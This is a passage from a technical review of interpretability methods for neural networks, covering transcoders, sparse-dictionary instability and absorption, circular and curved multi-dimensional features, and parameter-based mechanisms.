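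Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They counted a latent as interpretable only if it fires reliably for a human concept and changing it changes that concept in the output. They reproduced the basic results, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, and they had difficulty telling apart latents on similar themes. The coffee latent also fires on coffins, and the two words begin with the same four letters, so the latent may partly track spelling. A reader could easily miss this from a label such as "coffee", because the automated method writes labels from samples of activating text.

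### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. Suppose an MLP layer adds a "Paris" signal to the residual stream when the text mentions both France and capital cities. A dictionary trained on the layer's output might have a latent for Paris, but that latent would not show that the layer needed both France and capitals to produce the signal.

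A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to imitate the layer itself. It receives the layer's input *x* and tries to predict its output *m(x)*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ŷ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

L = |m(x) − ŷ|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The formulas are almost the same as an autoencoder's, but the error measures how far ŷ is from the layer's output instead of from *x*. The weights *eᵢ* show what a latent reads from the stream, and the direction *dᵢ* shows what it adds. In the invented example, one transcoder latent could read France and capitals with a weight of 1 each and have a constant of −1. If both readings are 1, its activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and it writes the Paris direction. If one reading is 1 and the other is 0, its activation is 0.

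Transcoders also make it easier to connect units in different layers. If an early latent writes direction *d* and a later one reads with weights *e*, the weight of their direct connection through the stream is *d* · *e*. If this weight is 1.5 and the early latent's activation is 2, the early latent adds 3 to the later latent's sum, apart from any rescaling by normalization. Two autoencoder latents on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed weight between them, because the effect passes through the layer's neurons and depends on what else is active.

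Separate transcoders for each layer have trouble with features that several layers build together. Templeton and colleagues called this spreading of features across layers "cross-layer superposition". They suspected that it is common in large models, because training puts little pressure on a model to keep a feature within one layer. If three successive layers each strengthen a signal for Paris, each layer's transcoder may need its own latent for it, with the three latents connected in a chain.

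In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. The predicted output of layer 5 is therefore the sum of contributions from active latents in layers 1 to 5. Training minimizes the total error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. One latent can supply the Paris signal in all three layers, which makes the explanation shorter. But if the original layers computed the signal in steps, the transcoder leaves out those steps.

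### Replacement models

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in language models. They replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder's predicted outputs and kept the original attention. On a varied set of prompts, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's about half of the time. An error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so small errors can add up.

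To study a particular prompt, the researchers built a second version of the model that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They ran the original model, recorded the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and added that difference back as an error term. If the true value of an output coordinate is 10 and the latents supply 8, the error term is 2. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The influence of one latent on another is then the product of an activation and a weight, so the researchers can draw a graph of how the latents lead to the answer.

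The exact match is not evidence that the latents are right. If the transcoder predicted 0 instead of 8, the error term would be 10 and the output would still match. The important measure is how much of the influence on the answer passes through latents rather than error terms, because the graph does not explain where error terms come from.

The team tested its graphs by changing activity inside the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included latents for Texas and for saying a capital. Replacing the Texas latents' activity with activity for California made the original model answer "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later got similar results on such questions by changing neuron activity in Llama. The Anthropic team said its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

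Transcoder latents belong to a substitute network, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and that network can produce the right output by a different method. Suppose a layer adds two digits. A transcoder could predict its output perfectly with 100 latents, one for each pair of digits, each writing the correct sum. The sparsity penalty would favour this solution because only one latent would be active at a time, but the transcoder would be looking up answers in a table while the layer was adding. Gao and colleagues similarly note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every vector with a single active latent and reveal no structure.

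A researcher has to test values outside the training data to tell the two apart. If the reading for the first digit were raised to 14 and the second digit were 3, a layer that adds would give 17, while the table has no entry for 14. Changing the original model along a latent's direction, as in the Dallas experiment, tests whether the later parts of the original respond as the graph predicts. Experiments on the inputs are also needed to test whether the original produced the signal in the way the latent's input weights suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

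## Dictionaries that disagree about the units

Researchers can retrain a dictionary on the same layer with a different size, a different sparsity setting, or only a different random initialization. If latents were the network's own units, a larger dictionary should keep a smaller one's latents and add new ones, and a new initialization should change only the order of the latents. Experiments since 2024 have cast doubt on both expectations.

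### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small dictionary could split into several in a larger one, and called this feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64 text split into three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting through the first letter of a token, a property that a program can check. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its open model Gemma 2. One of these dictionaries has two latents for tokens that begin with L, one for capital L and one for lower-case l. The researchers did not consider this split a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find.

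They found a worse problem in a latent for tokens that begin with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a small component along the "begins with S" direction, which the team had found with a linear probe. This component is about a fifth as large as the main S latent's, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much "begins with S" to the residual stream as the main S latent does on the tokens where it fires.

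Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The dictionary had therefore moved the information that "short" begins with S from the general latent to the specific one. They call this feature absorption.

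This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network stores "begins with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), each with strength 1, so the activations for "short" are (1, 1). Two latents with these directions need activations of 1 and 1, which add 2 to the penalty. If the "short" latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the same vector alone with an activation of 1.41, which adds only 1.41. The S latent can then be inactive on "short" and still fire on other words that begin with S. The same incentive can produce a latent for furry curves, but here the general latent also fails to fire on a word it should cover.

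An experiment on synthetic data with four known features confirmed this. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. The evidence is strong for spelling, but they did not measure absorption for other kinds of concept. A researcher who reads only the examples that activate a latent will not notice the ones where it should have activated but did not.

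Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for gaps of any kind in what latents respond to. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and had a language model write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. They tested 1,347 latents with very high automated interpretability scores from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

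The new passages were probably not at fault. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the failed ones as indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

Only about 6% of these interpretable latents missed half or more of the new passages. But the researchers had excluded about 79% of the latents they sampled, because those latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when they shortened the passages. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries can cover more concepts, but they seem to detect each one less reliably.

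### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by "stitching", or adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes.

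Suppose a picture contains a curve and a wheel, and the small dictionary has a latent only for curves. Adding a wheel latent from the larger dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, but adding another curve latent raises it, because the reconstructed curve becomes about twice as strong as it should be. Stitching can therefore separate latents that add information from latents that repeat what the small dictionary already captures.

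The researchers trained eight dictionaries on a layer of GPT-2 Small. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to lower its error. Adding all 657 of these "novel" latents cut the error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

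One novel latent in the larger dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary has no similar latent, and its error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on text where the novel latent is active. The larger dictionary's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

The other 879 latents resembled latents that the smaller dictionary already had. Swapping them in for their counterparts almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents.

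These results show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, as expected for a dictionary with no more latents than the layer has dimensions. More importantly, they show that a larger dictionary uses much of its extra capacity to describe the same information in narrower units. The exact numbers depend on a similarity threshold, which the researchers chose after examining the data and set to 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma Scope. They also acknowledged that they had not tested dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the experiment does not rule out a complete dictionary at some much larger size.

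### A dictionary of a dictionary

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta" dictionary had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system included meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such lists were informative, the team gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the right latent from five. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

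The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in larger dictionaries are made partly of directions that smaller dictionaries represent as separate latents.

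The meta-dictionary experiment is weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is not a basic unit. The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its list of parts leaves out much of what distinguishes a typical latent. The experiment also shows how the directions overlap, but not whether the language model uses the parts separately. Einstein's direction may contain a "German" part only because the model represents related things in similar directions, and the model could still treat Einstein as one thing.

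### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same MLP layer of a small Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the directions.

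Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a dictionary with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The latents that only one run found were harder to explain on average, but some were quite clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the automated test scored its description 0.87 out of 1. The closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. A researcher with only the second dictionary would not have known about the first latent.

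Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of latents matching between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and an older training method. In their own comparisons, latents matched more often between autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than between autoencoders of the newer kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

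These results show that no single run provides the definitive list of a network's features, but such a list might still exist, with each run finding a different part of it. If a layer had 80,000 features and each of two runs found 32,768 of them at random, about 41% of one run's latents would also appear in the other. Larger dictionaries should then agree more, since each would cover more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, though not decisively, because larger dictionaries probably include more rare features, and the rarest latents were the least likely to be shared.

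In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one dictionary had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few latents were near that figure. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

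Removing random samples of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to allow for unstable latents firing less often. Automated descriptions of unstable latents also referred more often to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

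The directions of the unstable latents lay in roughly the same region of the activation space in every run, so these latents were not just noise. Directions can share a region without matching individually. For example, suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 to any in the second, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In such a region, the whole space may be a better unit than any single direction.

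Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had argued that researchers should prioritize agreement between runs, and reported an average correlation of 0.80 between dictionaries with suitable design choices. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is a share of matching latents, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

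Repeatability can therefore improve, but a latent that recurs in every run is not necessarily a unit of the network. All the runs minimise the same loss, which favours absorption, so the same errors may appear in each run.

### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

Every network in these comparisons had been trained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*) found that dictionaries often score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. The team trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the same models as they were before training.

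A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated those latents. As a control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. The interpretable latents in random networks therefore depend on each token having the same vector each time it appears.

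As in the shuffled one-layer model, latents in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers", and another on "papers". Latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers, but only in the trained networks. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

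Heap and colleagues do not conclude that dictionaries fail on trained networks, whose latents may still capture learned computations.

### Nested dictionaries

Some researchers hope to avoid splitting by taking apart a network's weights instead of its activations, but others have tried to repair the dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first might consist of latents 1 to 1,000, the second of latents 1 to 4,000, and so on. Each has to rebuild the activations without help from the latents outside it, and the loss adds up all of their errors:

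L = Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|² + a sparsity term

Here *x̂ₘ* is the vector rebuilt from the first *m* latents.

The example with "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the S latent and the large one contains both latents. For the activations (1, 1), the small dictionary can rebuild (1, 0) if the S latent fires, with a squared error of 1. If the S latent stays silent, the small dictionary rebuilds only (0, 0), and the error is 2. The large dictionary can rebuild the vector exactly in both cases. Absorption still lowers an L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, but this saving is smaller than the extra error unless λ is above about 1.7.

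On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the general features without gaps, while an ordinary one did not. For a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" because that name had its own latent. On Gemma 2, Matryoshka dictionaries showed less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at isolating chosen concepts, but their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

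Absorption is therefore at least partly a side effect of the usual loss, which researchers can change. But the nested design does not show which units are correct, because researchers still choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries. It also does not guarantee that different runs find the same latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Whether the units have to be unique

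One defence of dictionaries is that concepts form hierarchies, so a dictionary with a latent for punctuation does not contradict one with separate latents for commas and full stops. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe feature discovery as cutting activation space into categories that researchers can divide further.

This explains splitting well but not absorption, since "begins with S, except for 'short'" is not a natural level in any hierarchy. It also does not fully explain why two dictionaries of the same size differ, unless each run happens to divide different categories.

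A more modest defence is that latents can be useful even if they are not unique. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. When they used single latents to classify text, the best size varied across the eight datasets. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives an example from networks that solve physics equations. Dictionaries trained from different seeds had little in common, but the study's measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable across networks.

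Defending latents in this modest way means giving up the claim that they are the network's basic units. It also means giving up the hope, which Paulo and Belrose trace to Elhage and Olah, that a full list of features might let researchers check that a model will never lie. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in design and evaluation complicate conclusions even about how well the method works.

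*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposed a common standard, an "atomic interpretable unit" basis. It requires each latent to have one meaning, no two latents to duplicate each other, the latents to cover all the relevant concepts, none to be dead, and few to be active at once. It does not require different runs to agree. It also assumes that a layer has a suitable number of concepts for the dictionary to match, which is hard to establish if dictionaries of different sizes just describe the layer at different levels of detail.

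Their measurements are useful even without that assumption. They argue that an average over all latents is misleading because a few latents account for much of the activation. They therefore calculate each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. If only two latents are active, at 4.5 and 1.5, the first has a dominance of 0.75. Across dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied about 8% of the total activation, and in some dictionaries more than 30%.

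The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more likely to duplicate others. This is compatible with the finding that stable latents are more important and easier to describe, because the stable group contains thousands of latents and a few dominant ones could be exceptions. In GPT-2 Small, sparser dictionaries had more dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. Zhang and Wang therefore leave open whether stronger sparsity separates activations into finer units or mainly concentrates them in fewer latents.

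## Weekdays on a circle and other features of more than one dimension

Two dictionaries may disagree because the network stores something that no set of single directions matches well. Days of the week, for example, repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and a network could reflect this by placing them on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported such circles in language models and argued that some features need more than one dimension.

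### Seven days in two dimensions

Suppose a network places the days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0).

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Reading along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.46 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.98 |
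| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.76 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.03 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The slanted direction in the last column gives each day a different value but puts the days out of order, with Sunday between Wednesday and Thursday. No direction keeps the days in order, because values that rise along one half of a circle must fall along the other half.

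On the circle, the same rotation adds two days to any day. It turns each point by two sevenths of a full turn, which sends (x, y) to (−0.223x − 0.975y, 0.975x − 0.223y). Sunday, at (0.623, −0.782), moves to (0.623, 0.782), which is Tuesday. The network could instead put the days on a line, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, but Sunday and Monday would be the furthest apart, and adding two days would need a special rule for the weekend.

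### When a feature counts as multi-dimensional

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a genuine two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. In their definition, a feature gives a list of numbers for each input on which it is active, where the 2020 glossary had allowed only one number. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, in either of these ways:

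1. The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
2. The points form a mixture of two sets that never overlap, and one set has fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is a code for breeds of dog in which each breed has its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts or a mixture. The two coordinates of the days on the circle are not independent, since a first coordinate of 0.62 means that the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. The mixture condition is harder to apply. Taken strictly, it makes seven exact points a mixture, because a straight line can pass through Thursday and Friday and miss the other five days.

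Engels and colleagues therefore used two graded measures. The first is the minimum information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. They conceded that this makes reducibility a matter of degree, and possibly subjective.

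### How a dictionary covers a circle

The sparsity penalty favors covering a circle with many latents. Two latents pointing along the axes could rebuild every point on the circle above, but because latent activations cannot be negative, the dictionary would need a bias of (−1, −1). Monday would then need activations of 2 and 1, which add 3 to the penalty. A dictionary with one latent pointing at each day could rebuild Monday with a single activation of 1. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would need two activations of about 0.55, which add about 1.1 to the penalty.

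Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle. An autoencoder with two latents used both on every point, while one with ten spread its directions around the circle and used only a few at a time. They noted that the ten directions are not a natural choice. Turning all of them by the same small angle would cover the circle equally well.

Neighbouring latents on a circle point in similar directions, so the team searched for circles by grouping latents with high cosine similarity. They sorted about 25,000 latents for one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone and plotted them along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. They inspected roughly 500 clusters and found three that showed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one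 with the years of the 20th century. On a score that combined the two measures, the days cluster ranked 9th of the 1,000, the months cluster 28th and the years cluster 15th.

In the open model Mistral 7B, the team inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They could not say whether irreducible features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering was too weak to find them.

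### Sums on the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is about chance. A network can therefore have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

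In the two better models, the researchers then fitted a linear probe that maps activations at the starting day's token to positions on a circle. They moved the point to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components.

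A probe trained to find a circle might find one that the model does not use, so the researchers repeated the test in Mistral with the plane from the dictionary cluster. They measured the old answer's score minus the new answer's, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect. In layer 8, the dictionary's plane gave −2.01 and the trained probe gave −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the dictionary's plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.03. This is good evidence that the cluster captures something the model uses, at least for these sums.

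Intervening on the weekday plane tests whether the model uses it, but is weaker evidence that the plane contains one feature instead of two directions that vary together. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a multi-dimensional feature is purely statistical and does not depend on interventions. They also moved the activation to places inside and outside the circle, and the pattern of Mistral's answers implied that the angle encodes the day.

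### Olah's reply

Olah responded to the first version of the paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. He thought the 2022 definition of a linear representation had conflated two claims. The first is that each feature has one dimension. The second, which he considered much more important, is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and intensify by scaling.

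The circle meets both requirements for linearity, which are addition and scaling. The vector for a French sentence about Tuesday can be the sum of a point for Tuesday and a point for French. A stronger signal for Tuesday is a longer vector in the same direction, such as (1.25, 1.56) instead of (0.62, 0.78), so the angle gives the day and the length gives the intensity. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the circle in GPT-2 grew with intensity, making the shape more like a cone. They accepted the distinction between linear and one-dimensional features, and changed their title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

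On this view, most of the earlier evidence for directions still holds. Each point on the circle defines a ray, the set of all its scaled versions, and each ray has a fixed meaning. A researcher who cares only about Tuesday can therefore probe for it or steer towards it along one direction. But Olah pointed out that treating each ray as a feature would produce infinitely many features, because a circle has infinitely many rays and none is privileged.

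He also suggested evidence that would favour treating a group of directions as one continuous feature, such as a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report a similar test on Mistral, using phrases such as "very late on Monday". Very early times on a day shifted towards the day before, and very late times shifted towards the day after. The model also placed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

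### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a feature with a more complicated shape in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, often inside a space with more dimensions. The model can predict where lines will break in documents with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit, even though its input is tokens rather than characters.

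The team found ten latents that track the count. Their ranges overlap, so usually two are active at a time. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at 45 to 65. They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. These averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The ten latents together reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

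The team tested the six-dimensional space by intervention. Removing it seriously damaged only predictions of line breaks, and replacing its contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), and that result alone could have suggested that the model stores the count along one direction.

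One reason for the model to use a curve is that attention compares two quantities by taking the dot product of vectors. If the count and the line width were both lengths along one direction, the dot product would multiply them. For a width of 50, counts of 40, 50 and 60 would give 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, with no peak at the end of the line. If both were angles on a circle, the product would be highest where they matched. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, so that the product peaks slightly before the end of the line.

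The team regards the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They think splitting the curve into latents makes an explanation longer, which they call a "complexity tax". Even so, the latents led them to the curve. Their first attempts used probes and interventions but no dictionary, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. A geometric description also takes a lot of work, and is hard to produce for a concept that does not vary along a known scale.

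An outside team studied the same task in open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. It also found latents whose activation rises and falls with position, but automatically generated labels often missed the latents' role in counting.

### Latents as pieces of one object

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how dictionaries handle such shapes in general. They found curved arrangements for days, colours, years and temperatures in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved the activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

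Ideally, a dictionary would use a small, fixed group of latents that spans the space containing the whole curve. Alternatively, each latent could cover a separate stretch of the curve. The researchers trained dictionaries of five designs and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution: many partly redundant latents with overlapping ranges. Rebuilding a shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. When the shape represented calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade.

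The team also compared five similarity measures for finding which latents belong together, using the three most important latents for each of three shapes. Cosine similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering, failed to separate the groups. The best measures were based on which latents fire together and which exclude each other. The test covered only nine latents, but the result supports the suspicion that the 2024 search missed features because of its clustering.

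Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves may also explain why dictionaries differ between runs, since two runs can divide the same curve at different points. This fits the finding that unstable latents in GPT-2 lie in roughly the same region in every run. The paper offers this as an untested explanation, and it would not apply to latents unrelated to a continuous quantity.

The 2020 essay claimed that features correspond to directions. If these studies are right, a feature may instead be a subspace or a curve within one, and several latents may be pieces of one feature. Ten latents for character count would then not be ten features, and a larger dictionary may only divide the same curve more finely. Each piece can still pass a test for having one meaning, such as "35 to 55 characters". Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to recombine the pieces, and Bhalla and colleagues describe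 their own method as a workaround.

### Codes that use magnitude

Circles and curves still fit Olah's broader definition of linearity, but a code found in small recurrent networks does not. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks called gated recurrent units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and store their entire memory in a single activation vector.

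The researchers first looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. In networks with 1,024 neurons, replacing a symbol by changing the activations in its subspace produced the intended sequence every time. In networks with 48 or 64 neurons it never worked, although those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols did no better in these smaller networks.

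The small networks store each symbol's position in a sequence in the size of its vector. Suppose symbol A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, B becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the dominant symbol, A, and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0, 0.11), so the next symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), which is the last B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next.

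In this code, "B in second place" and "B in third place" share a direction, so no linear readout can separate them. The vectors still add, but their length no longer represents intensity, since multiplying the vector for "B in third place" by ten gives the vector for "B in second place". This resembles packing two values into one number, which the 2022 paper on superposition described as unlikely to be common.

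When the researchers edited symbols by adding a vector with a learned scaling for each position, they got the intended sequence 87% of the time in networks with 64 neurons. Without the scaling, they succeeded only 21% of the time. The scaled edits worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, where edits to separate subspaces had worked perfectly. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that its units are the only correct ones.

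The small networks were under strong pressure to use magnitude, because giving every symbol its own direction at every position would have required about 300 distinguishable directions in 64 dimensions. The code also suits a task in which the network recalls symbols strictly in order, and Csordás and colleagues doubt that it could work as a general memory. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers also have to fit a huge number of features into a small residual stream, but the study did not test any.

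## Parameter components, or mechanisms as the unit

Neurons, directions, latents and curves are all patterns in a network's activations, which change with every input, while the weights that compute those activations stay fixed. Since January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, most of whom later worked at Goodfire, have looked for basic units in the weights. They call these units mechanisms.

### The case against activation features

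Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, started from known problems with sparse dictionaries. Different dictionaries give different units, their reconstructions lose information, favoring sparseness may lead to the wrong units, and the method does not explain why some latents lie on circles. Braun and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how to get from a list of latents to the computations that produce them.

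Part of the difficulty is that a dictionary learns only from activation vectors, which depend on the text as well as the network. Heap and colleagues found latents with clear labels in transformers with random weights, which shows that patterns in text can be enough to produce such units. A dictionary can therefore describe structure that the network never uses.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) also argues that a transcoder can compute things that the MLP layer it imitates cannot, because it is much wider and often has a different nonlinear function. It can end up with a lookup table where the layer does arithmetic. To choose a transcoder that works the way the layer does, a researcher would need to know in advance what kind of computation the layer performs. The mismatch makes it hard to tell which weights to change to edit one behaviour, or whether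 an explanation will hold on a different kind of text.

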